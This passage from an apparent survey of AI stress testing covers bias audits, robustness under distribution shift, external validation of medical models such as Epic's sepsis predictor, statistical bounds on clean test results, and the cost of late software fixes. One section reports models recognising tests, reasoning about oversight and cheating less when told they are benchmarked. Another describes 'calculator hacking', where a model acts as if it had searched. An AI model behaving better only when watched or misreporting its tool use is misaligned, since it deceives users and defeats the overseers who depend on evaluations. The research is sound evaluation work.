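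Testing many groups also creates false alarms. If no model were biased, 1,386 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would still produce about 69 significant differences. Correcting for this makes real differences harder to detect, so researchers who report a null result should also say how large a difference the test could have missed. In the first part of the pain study, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.

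Running more prompts on the same cases makes the results for those cases more precise, but gives little evidence about whether other cases would produce the same results. Tessler's 2.04 million responses came from 100 cases, and Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 basic profiles in each field.

Averages can also hide changes that cancel out, as model A's did. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined nearly one million résumé summaries and found that changing the name altered how models described the same applicant, but did not consistently favour any group.

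Another objection is that names signal more than race or sex. Keita and colleagues note that they can also suggest education, income and citizenship, so a gap in results between names might reflect class. Using many names per group reduces the influence of any single name, but not of a connotation they share. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) therefore uses names that people had rated as similarly competent and hard-working.

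Some evidence suggests that the objection matters less than it might. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) found that race and sex accounted for nearly all the variation in how often employers contacted applicants with 76 different first names. Quirks of individual names are therefore unlikely to explain the differences, at least for human employers, but employers may have been responding to a class association shared by all the names in a group rather than to race. The distinction may not matter to an applicant, since neither race nor class is a good reason to reject her.

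The cause of a bias matters to a developer trying to correct it. *EQUITRIAGE* ran a test that changed only the stated sex and kept the name the same. Gemini-3-Flash no longer showed a bias against women, but DeepSeek-V3.1 still gave the woman the less urgent rating 1.57 times as often as the man. Deleting names might therefore help with Gemini, but it would not be enough for DeepSeek.

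## Do failures in a stress test predict failures in use?

A stress test can mislead in two ways. It can find a fault that never matters in use, or miss one that later causes failures. For example, a cow classifier may fail on photographs with a purple tint, but farmers don't upload such photographs. A classifier that passes every test with grass and sand backgrounds may still fail on photographs taken at dusk if nobody tested it on any.

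Measuring how often a stress test misses a failure or raises a false alarm would require testing many models, releasing all of them and waiting to see which fail. If 20 of 100 models would fail in use, and a test flagged 15 of those and 10 of the others, a flagged model would have a 60% chance of failing (15 of 25) and a model that passed about a 7% chance (5 of 75). Such figures are hard to get because a developer who believes an alarm will repair or withhold the model, and then nobody learns whether the alarm was false. Most of the evidence is instead about whether models that do better on a test also do better on data from elsewhere, which is easier to measure.

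### Artificial and natural changes

Many tests of image models use artificial changes, such as blur or added noise, because they are easy to make. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They checked whether models that perform well under artificial changes also perform well under natural ones, meaning unaltered pictures from a new source.

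More accurate models tend to do better on shifted data too, so Taori and colleagues removed that effect first. They used ordinary models to work out β(x), the accuracy on the new pictures that usually goes with an accuracy of x on the standard test. A model's *effective robustness* is how far it beats that expectation:

ρ(*f*) = acc_new(*f*) − β(acc_standard(*f*))

If ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test usually score 70% on the new pictures, a model that scores 80% and 73% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

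Effective robustness to artificial corruptions barely predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a later re-creation of the ImageNet test. The correlation was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. For adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes computed to fool a model, the correlation was −0.05. Several models did very well on the artificial tests but gained little or nothing on ImageNetV2. Results on the other natural datasets were similar.

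ImageNetV2 was a hard test of whether results on the corruptions predict how well models do on other images. It contains ordinary photographs, so there was no strong reason to expect models that cope with blur or fog to do better on it. There was also little variation to predict, since even the best of the more accurate models scored only about two points above expectation.

Later work found better agreement when the artificial change resembled the real one. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared artificial corruptions with photographs taken in real bad weather, using models that label every pixel of a scene. Accuracy on the two correlated at 0.78 to 0.86 when averaged over object types, and at 0.69 to 0.77 when averaged over pixels. Part of this agreement may just reflect that better models do better on both, an effect that Taori and colleagues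 removed but these plain accuracies include. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others. A developer who expects fog can learn something from artificial fog, but an average over dozens of unrelated corruptions is a poor measure of how a model will perform on new data in general.

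### Radiology models at other hospitals

Medicine has the most data on how models perform outside the place where they were developed. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covers 86 published algorithms that researchers had tested on both their own data and outside data. On the outside data, 70 of them (81%) did worse. If the source made no difference, about half would do worse by chance. The loss was at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 algorithms (49%) and at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). Yu and colleagues found no feature of the studies that was associated with a larger loss, so a hospital cannot tell from a paper's design which algorithms will perform as well on outside data.

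A second review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, could compare inside and outside results in 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average, and 78% of the studies reported a drop of 10% or less, but results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

Both reviews may understate the problem, because they cover only studies whose researchers ran an outside test and published the result, and because outside data can share a shortcut with the training data, as the COVID-19 X-rays did. A good result on outside data also doesn't guarantee a good result in a clinic. *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care* (Kumar, Dougherty and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial program, cleared by the US regulator, that looks for neck fractures in scans. The program found about 90% of the fractures in one large study, but about 55% in a later evaluation in ordinary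 practice.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, developed a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff when it is high. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

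Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays there, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Their 2021 paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reports an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), even though it flagged 18% of all patients. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight people to find one case. It flagged just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

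Much of the gap came from how Epic defined success. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that was not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotics as an input. An antibiotic order is a good sign of sepsis because the doctor already suspects it, so it is a shortcut for a model meant to warn the doctor.

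In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this mattered. They took the model's scores for 77,582 stays at the same hospital and changed only which predictions they included in the evaluation.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
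| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before staff ordered tests or treatment for it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had acted before the patient met the criteria. The model's predictions from before staff acted were no better than guessing.

The shortcut does not explain the whole drop between the last two rows. Less information about the patient is available early in a stay, so the task is harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that did not use clinicians' orders, and its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for Epic's model.

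A test before deployment could have shown most of this. The last row of the table requires only order times, which hospital records already contain, and a hospital could have run the model silently on its own patients before switching on the alerts. But there was no stated requirement that the model flag sepsis before staff suspect it. One hospital's result would not have shown how well the model worked at others, though. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) list AUCs ranging from 0.54 to 0.72 at nine other hospitals.

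Epic disputed the criticism. In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it reduces false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would also miss more cases, and it would not change the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. In 2024 a spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had published evidence of better patient outcomes with the model. The model could improve outcomes even with a low AUC, for instance if the alerts make staff more watchful. Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in how soon patients with sepsis received antibiotics.

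Patel and colleagues also compared Epic's figures with outside results for its other prediction models.

| What the model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled AUC from outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death (end-of-life care index) | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

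The deterioration model performed as its developer had reported, so a developer's test is not always misleading. Some of the other gaps reflect the outside researchers' choice of patients. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life index covered only cancer patients, and the third, which covered 215,731 older adults, found an AUC of 0.82.

Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, and this time its performance figures were close to those measured in use. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 in live use at four health systems, compared with Epic's 0.83 to 0.86. On the same patients, the first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The new model's AUC fell by only about 0.02 when the researchers counted just the predictions made before clinicians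 showed signs of suspecting sepsis. These results exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. Those patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases.

Even a well-tested model needs local checks. Four health systems each tuned a sepsis model to their own records, but to catch 60% of cases, one had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. At a threshold of 37, the system that needed 14 would have caught fewer than 60%. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version of the model.

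### How little a clean result proves

Many stress tests end with no failures at all, which is weaker evidence than it looks. For *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound is the failure probability *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A model that completes 300 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 1%. If people use it ten million times, it could fail up to 100,000 times. The true rate may well be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

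The formula assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same mix of cases as real use. Stress tests seldom meet either condition. Three hundred sentences made from ten templates may behave more like ten trials than 300, because a model that handles one sentence from a template will usually handle the rest. With ten independent trials, the upper bound is 26%. Running one prompt 300 times gives a bound for that prompt only.

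The tester also picks the cases, usually from failures that somebody has already imagined. If the test contains no photographs taken at dusk, even a million correct results give no upper bound on the failure rate at dusk. Choosing harder cases than users will bring can make the bound cautious, but only for the kinds of case in the test. Use also changes with the seasons, the news and what people discover the model can do, so a sample that represents use in March may not represent use in September.

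If a developer finds five failures in 300 trials, fixes them and reruns the same 300 trials, the model may pass them all. But the 3/*n* bound no longer applies, because the developer changed the model to suit those cases.

### Training on the test

A test can become useless if developers repeatedly fix failures by training the model on examples like those in the test. For example, a bank whose loan model fails a name-swapping test might add thousands of name-swapped applications to the training data. The new model would pass but could still infer an applicant's background from their college.

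A stress test can become a poor guide to robustness on natural data once developers train models for it. The best evidence comes from the models that Taori and colleagues tested. Researchers had trained or redesigned 86 of them to be more robust, often with altered pictures. Many of these did far better than ordinary models on artificial corruptions or attacks, but few improved on natural data. Accuracy under artificial brightness changes or blur was among the better predictors of natural robustness, yet models trained on bright or blurred pictures gained little of it.

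There were exceptions. Models trained to resist attacks gave more consistent answers on neighbouring video frames than their standard accuracy would suggest, but they were usually less accurate on those frames than ordinary models. Training on much more data, and more varied data, also helped slightly on several natural datasets. On ImageNetV2, it reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5 at best.

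A test can also become less useful over time, even if no one trains on it. Researchers built ImageNet-A from photographs that one network, a ResNet-50, had misclassified. Networks slightly better than the ResNet-50 gained at least eight points on ImageNet-A for every point they gained on the standard test. Much of the difficulty was specific to the ResNet-50. The same could happen to SpuriVerse, which started from GPT-4o's mistakes.

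### Models that recognise a test

A language model can also behave differently because the input looks like a test. OpenAI's study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from tests or from real use. The model labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The main giveaways were in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

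Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about being tested unprompted. In tests designed to tempt the model into misconduct, its written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The model reasoned about how it was being overseen or graded in 62% to 76% of the test runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

None of these figures measures how much the model's behaviour changed. peralice's experiment tested this more directly, and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less when told that its task was part of a benchmark. If other models react the same way, a test will make them look safer than they are when they can detect that it is a test.

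### Forecasts from replayed conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to avoid both unrepresentative cases and recognisable tests by using real conversations that users had held with an earlier ChatGPT model. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. The share it flagged was the forecast for the new model in use. After release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model.

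The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers compared the forecasts with those from an older kind of stress test, which used difficult prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. When a rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, while the difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. This comparison uses few cases, because the older test covered only nine of the 20 kinds. Over all 20, the replays were right 84% of the time.

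Forecasts of the rates themselves were usually within a factor of two to five of the measured rates. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between the two was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so forecasts can correlate highly with the measured rates just by ranking the common kinds above the rare ones.

A simpler method is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the replays were no more accurate than this assumption overall. They were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. A developer mostly needs a warning when the model's behavior changes, so the replays may still be worth running.

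The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and then acts as if it had done a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay system and the live product. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even so, an audit of replayed conversations would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared.

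The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the results from live use, but they had updated the method after the model came out. They analysed the earlier releases in hindsight, so these were not quite forecasts made before release. The same grader also judged both the replays and the live conversations. If it overlooks a kind of deception in the replays, it will overlook it in the live conversations too, and the forecast will look accurate.

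Outsiders can run a less accurate version by replaying conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. In 63.9% of comparisons, these replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private data.

Agents are harder to replay because the files and services they depend on have since changed, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate those systems' responses, giving it access to the original code and records of past responses. When a GPT-5.4 judge had to pick the real run out of a pair, it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance.

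Replays are still likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a replay of one million, and a replay of that size with no failures is still consistent with a rate of about 30 in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and then correcting for the imbalance, much as importance sampling does for simulated crashes. That would not help test a model's new tools or abilities, because the old conversations contain no requests that use them, so testers still have to invent those situations themselves.

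## Do software records show that late fixes cost more?

Even if a stress test predicts failures well, running it early is worthwhile only if finding those failures early reduces their cost. The usual argument that it does comes from conventional software, where developers have long been taught that a fault becomes far more expensive to fix the longer it goes unnoticed. This claim is about *repair cost*, which for ordinary software is the work of correcting a fault and checking the correction. It leaves out *harm cost*, the losses a failure causes before anyone corrects it.

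*Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* (Boehm, 1983) explains why late fixes should cost more. Barry Boehm, who worked at the American defence contractor TRW, divided a project into phases in which developers write down the requirements, design the program, code it, test it and put it into operation. Each phase builds on the one before. Suppose the requirements for a ticket-booking program wrongly state that all prices are in whole dollars. Someone who notices the mistake that afternoon can fix it by changing one sentence, but once the program is in use, developers may have to change the database, the payment screens, the receipts and the manual, and then test everything again.

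### Boehm's curve

Boehm drew the cost of fixing an error as a line that climbs steeply from the requirements phase to operation, with a second, flatter line for smaller projects. He based the steeper line on results from TRW, IBM, the telephone company GTE and Bell Labs, mostly from large systems of the 1970s. He first reported the effect in 1976, but most people cite the version in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*.

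Quoted ratios vary widely. McConnell (2001), in *An Ounce of Prevention*, repeats a figure from a 1988 article by Boehm and Philip Papaccio that requirements errors cost 50 to 200 times as much to fix once they reach users. Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, put the cost of a fix after delivery at "often 100 times" the cost during requirements and design. They added "often" because the ratio for small, non-critical systems was closer to 5 to 1. They also noted that good architecture lowers the ratio even for large critical systems by confining most fixes to small, separate parts of the program.

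The highest figures come from NASA. In *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004) estimated that a requirements error costs 21 to 78 times as much to fix during integration and testing as during the requirements phase, and 29 to more than 1,500 times as much in operation. These estimates are for projects that include hardware, such as a large spacecraft or a military aircraft, and one of the three estimation methods used a hypothetical project.

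Boehm also cited a fairly well-controlled IBM study in which inspections saved a net 23% of programmers' time during the coding phase and reduced errors in operation by 38%. Because the 23% already accounts for the time spent on inspections, it is more direct evidence than a curve of repair costs that early checks can save time overall.

### How thin the sources are

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced the ratios to their sources. Nearly every citation they found led to Boehm's 1981 book or related works. They could not examine the data behind the book, and for two of its four sources they could not tell whether "cost" meant working time or money.

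The NASA report also contains a table of nine "studies" of the cost of errors. Menzies and colleagues looked up each one and found that only Boehm's book had real project data behind it. The table below shows what they found behind each entry and the listed cost of fixing a requirements error during testing. Where an entry lists a cost for the requirements phase, that cost is 1.

| Basis of the entry | Relative cost in testing |
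|---|---|
| Data from several projects (Boehm's book) | 50 |
| Extrapolation from defect counts in one project | 51 |
| Pen-and-paper exercise | 50 |
| Source missing from the bibliography | 37 |
| Four fictitious examples | 40, 40, 75 and 250 |
| No data given | 1,000 |

The first three figures seem to confirm one another, but only the first came from measured costs.

Another widely copied chart is attributed to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". According to the essay *I ****ing hate Science*, the writer Laurent Bossavit searched for the study and found that the institute, if it existed, was an internal training programme. Nobody has found any data behind the chart. TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013) quotes Bossavit as saying that the evidence for Boehm's curve "just isn't up to any reasonable standard of 'research'".

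Some industry reports are more specific but no easier to check. At a workshop, participants from Toshiba and IBM gave ratios of 1:137 and 1:117 between early fixes and fixes after delivery on large projects, but did not provide the underlying data.

Raw data are also unavailable for the projects that showed small increases. Menzies and colleagues cite NASA data in which certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late, and a million-line missile defence system on which the cost of fixes rose only slowly during coding and testing. The older literature therefore cannot settle whether late fixes cost more.

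### What 171 projects showed

Menzies and colleagues then analysed 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, web portals and medical devices. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University that requires detailed records. Two of the four researchers worked for the institute. Half the projects lasted 61 days or less, and the median team had six people.

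Developers timed their work, leaving out interruptions. For each defect, they logged the phase in which someone had introduced it and the phase in which someone removed it. The researchers calculated

time to fix = working time on a task / number of defects in that task

If three people spend 30 minutes each reviewing a design and find nine defects, each defect counts as 10 minutes of work. That time covers finding the defect, correcting it and checking the correction.

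The formula tends to make late defects look slow to fix, because when a long test finds a single defect, all of the test's time counts toward that defect. A finding that late defects take no longer to fix is therefore more convincing than it would be if the formula made them look quick. But the formula also averages fix times within a task. If one test session finds nine defects that take 5 minutes each and one that takes 155, all ten count as 20 minutes, so a few very slow fixes could go unnoticed.

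The table gives the median minutes per defect. The first column of times is for the earliest check with enough data, usually a review of the same phase's work.

| Where the defect arose | Earliest check | Unit test | Integration test | System test | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 | 12 | 15 | 11 | – |
| Planning | 8 | 24 | – | – | – |
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 | – |
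| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 14 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 | 16 |

A design error took 11 minutes to fix in design review and 13 in system test. For requirements errors, the median fix time rose from 13 minutes in requirements review to 24 in system test, but this difference was not significant. The only significant increase was for planning errors, which took three times as long to fix in unit test as in requirements review. These increases are all far smaller than the 40-fold or 100-fold increases in Boehm's charts.

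Greg Wilson had taught Boehm's curve for over twenty years, but in his review of the study he accepted that the curve was wrong (Wilson, 2021).

The data rule out a steep general rise in these projects but are compatible with a modest one. A difference counted as significant only if it passed a test at 99% confidence and fixes from one phase took longer than fixes from the other in at least about 60% of random pairs. Some groups may have had as few as 30 defects. Fix times also varied widely, with the middle half spanning 108 minutes for requirements errors in system test, so the analysis could easily have missed a real doubling.

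Wherever there were enough data, the median fix also took 1.1 to 2.5 times as long in integration and system test as at the earliest check. The slowest fixes show a similar pattern. One requirements error in ten took at least 42 minutes to fix in requirements review and at least 126 minutes in system test.

Menzies and colleagues wrote that they found "no evidence" of a delayed issue effect, but they had defined the effect as a very large one, in which fixing an issue in one phase takes longer than the sum of the times for all earlier phases. By that definition, the median time to fix a requirements error in system test would have to exceed 100 minutes. A much smaller effect would still matter to a manager who would be glad to halve the time spent on such errors.

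The teams' working method might also explain why late fixes took little effort. It includes personal reviews and group inspections throughout a project, and the teams removed 44% of their defects before coding began. Menzies and colleagues argue that the method mostly improves record-keeping and could not by itself eliminate a widespread problem, but accept that its discipline may have contributed to the result. If it did, a team that dropped its early reviews because late fixes seemed easy might then find those fixes harder.

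Project size may also matter, because most of these projects were small and Boehm had already drawn a flatter line for small projects. The researchers looked for a steep rise within subsets of the data, but the two largest subsets had only 17 and 12 projects, too few to test whether the effect persists in particular kinds of work.

The study also did not record how serious each defect was, and about a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation. Boehm and Basili cite an analysis of nine large IBM products in which about 0.3% of the defects caused about 90% of the downtime. A typical fix time is a poor guide to how badly such defects affect the people who depend on the software.

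### Does the result carry over to fixes after delivery?

The data from the 171 projects end at delivery, so they do not test the most important claim here, that a fault costs more to fix once people are using the product.

Menzies and colleagues argue that the early phases are still informative. Boehm's charts show costs rising 40-fold or 100-fold before delivery, so if the charts were right, most of the effect should appear during development. Since the 171 projects show nothing close to that increase, the researchers see little reason to expect a large effect later.

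This is a good argument against Boehm's curve, because costs in projects that followed it would have risen much more steeply before delivery. It is weaker as a forecast. The time to fix a design error rose from 11 minutes in design review to 14 in acceptance test, seven steps later, an average of 3.5% per step. If delivery were just one more step, the next figure would be about 14.5 minutes.

But delivery adds new tasks. Someone has to diagnose the fault from a customer's description, repair every version still in use and send the correction to all users. Suppose the correction itself takes 14 minutes both before and after delivery, but issuing an update after delivery takes another six hours. The time per fix would be flat until delivery and then rise about 27-fold, and no trend from the earlier phases would predict that rise.

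The size of that jump depends on how the software reaches its users. Menzies and colleagues cite a 1995 report from the telecoms company Nortel, which found that the cost of a patch increased exponentially from system test to the field. They also note that Facebook could send out a new version of its 1.5-gigabyte program in 30 minutes, and did so every day. But if a device has no internet connection, the customer may have to ship it back or an engineer may have to visit, as Derek Jones points out in a comment under his Shape of Code post *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021).

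The NASA estimates are also least certain at this point. Between integration testing and operation, the lowest estimate rises from 21 to 29, while the highest rises from 78 to more than 1,500. Fixing an error after delivery could therefore cost anywhere from about 1.4 to about 19 times as much as fixing it during integration testing.

### Newer records

Jones has also looked at a more recent set of 35,367 fixes from 39 projects. In Shape of Code's *Time-to-fix when mistake discovered in a later project phase* (2020), he analysed 7,503 fixes from one of these projects, which developed safety-critical software for aircraft. Fixes took slightly longer when more phases separated making a mistake from correcting it, but the number of phases explained just 6% of the variation in fix times. Allowing for who made the fix raised that to 14%, and the slowest developers took about twice as long as the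 fastest.

The 6% figure does not measure how steep the rise is. If individual fixes take anywhere from one minute to several hours, the average could double with distance even though distance explains little of the variation. In his 2021 post, Jones modelled the time to fix as growing with the square root of the distance. Under a pure square-root rule, a mistake found four phases later would take twice as long to fix as one found one phase later. That increase would be worth avoiding, but it is much smaller than the one Boehm's curve shows.

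These fixes are not independent evidence. *The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021) explains that the companies used the same Team Software Process as the 171 projects and that the records come from the same institute's data warehouse. William Nichols, who collected the data, also co-wrote the 2016 study. In his experience, however, timing can still matter. He reports that tools that check source code automatically did not slow initial development, because finding and fixing defects with them was much faster than dealing with the same defects in testing.

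Much of that advantage may come from cheaper detection rather than cheaper correction. Jones argues that other kinds of mistake can cost more to find early. People who won't read a requirements document may be happy to try a running program, and some coding mistakes appear only when developers put the parts together. Finding these mistakes early saves money only if the saving on repairs exceeds the extra cost of looking for them sooner.

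The most relevant new data include fixes made after release. In *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) compared 7,128 defects found after release in open-source projects with an equal number found before release in the same projects. They sorted the defects into the two groups using labels, wording and who reported each one. They checked 400 of these decisions by hand and found that 12 were wrong.

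In C and C++ programs, defects found after release took longer to fix and needed more complex code changes. In Java programs, the effort was more uniform. This supports the claim that defects take more effort to fix after release in some software, but the difference between languages is another reason to doubt that a single ratio applies to all software.

Open-source projects also seldom record hours of work. A repository shows when someone opened and closed a report, but a volunteer may leave an easy fix for three weeks and then finish it in ten minutes. Jones and Nichols warn that even on commercial projects, dates are a poor measure of effort for small tasks, because people often work on them in short bursts over several days. The greater complexity of the code changes is better evidence of extra work, since leaving a report open does not make the code change longer.

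Defects found after release may also differ from those found earlier. Cotroneo and colleagues found that post-release defects were concentrated in older code that developers had changed often. Such faults might have been difficult to fix at any time, and the same difficulty may be why testing missed them. For example, a fault that appears only after a program has run for a week is easy to miss in a one-hour test. It would also be slow to fix before release, because a developer would need another week to check whether the correction worked.

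## What does a late discovery cost in an AI system, and when does earlier testing pay?

The records that Menzies and colleagues analysed cover ordinary software and end at delivery. Developers fix a fault in such software by rewriting the lines that cause it. A shortcut in a trained model has no such lines, so developers have to change the model's internal numbers, usually by retraining it, and then check how the new model behaves. The repair cost consists of the labour and computing needed for these steps.

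The harm cost builds up separately, for as long as people use the faulty model. A rough estimate is

harm cost = failures per day × average loss per failure × days until the correction

A late discovery can be expensive even when the repair costs no more than it would have earlier, because harm accumulates while the failure goes unnoticed. Suppose a bank's loan model wrongly rejects ten applicants a day, at an average loss of $500 each. The harm comes to $15,000 if the bank notices after three days and $3.65 million if it notices after two years, even if the repair takes one afternoon in both cases.

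### Retraining only the last layer

A repair can be very cheap if the model has already learned the right feature and just gives it too little weight. An image classifier first turns a picture into a list of numbers, its features. The last layer then multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + ...

Suppose a classifier has only two features. The first is 1 for a cow's body and −1 for a camel's, and the second is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. The classifier adds the weighted features, and a positive score means "cow". If the weights are 1 for the animal and 2 for the ground, a cow on sand scores 1 − 2 = −1 and is labeled a camel. Cutting the ground weight to 0.2, without changing the rest of the network, raises the score to 0.8 and corrects the label.

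In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) first checked whether networks that rely on a shortcut have also learned the right feature. Their bird classifier, trained on Waterbirds, was right 73.8% of the time on its worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, that figure rose to 93.7%. For a classifier trained without any birds on unusual backgrounds, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. Both classifiers had learned to recognise the birds, but the background could outweigh the bird in their predictions.

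The researchers then threw away the last layer and trained a new one on a smaller set of examples, with equal numbers from every group. The table shows accuracy before and after.

| Task | Misleading feature | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Blond or not | Sex | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
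| Toxic comment or not | Groups mentioned | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The average fell because it reflects the mix of examples in the training data, where the shortcut usually works. A well-known method that trains the whole network with extra weight on the worst-performing group did about as well on most of these tasks. But it needs several full training runs to find good settings, whereas training a new last layer takes minutes on one graphics processor, even with 1.2 million pictures.

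Computing is only part of the repair cost, since the balanced set also needs group labels. Retraining the last layer also can't supply a feature that the network lacks. Kirichenko and colleagues tried it on a network that favoured texture over shape, and tested the network on pictures in which the two conflict. A new last layer raised the share of pictures classified by shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training a whole network on pictures with altered textures raised it to 81.4%, so replacing only the last layer gave about a fifth of that improvement.

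### Correcting each answer as it comes

A company that rents a model through an interface cannot retrain any layer, but it can sometimes cancel out a shortcut when using the model. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* for a model that grades maths solutions and tends to agree with the user. They gave the model each solution three times, once with the user saying it was correct, once saying it was incorrect and once saying they were unsure, and then combined the three answers.

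Suppose the model gives a solution a 90% chance of being right if the user approves of it, 20% if the user disapproves and 55% if the user is unsure. The plain average is 55%, whatever the user originally wrote. In general, if *s* is a value of the shortcut, *x_s* is the input edited to have that value and *w_s* is its weight, the corrected prediction is

*f*(x) = Σ *w_s* × M(*x_s*)

where M is the original model's prediction and the weights add up to 1.

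Matton and colleagues proved that fixed weights put the examples in the best order that any predictor without the shortcut could achieve, provided that the edits are perfect and the shortcut affects the text independently of the relevant content. Under those conditions, the shortcut shifts the model's log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by the same amount for every example with the same value of *s*:

λ(*s*) = ln[P(*s* | right) / P(*s* | wrong)]

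If an opinion accompanied 5% of the right solutions in training and 95% of the wrong ones, λ is ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94, which lowers a 90% chance of being right to 32%. Because the shift is the same for every solution, averaging over the same set of opinions doesn't change their ranking. The averaged probabilities can still be too high or too low, which matters if they are compared with a fixed cutoff.

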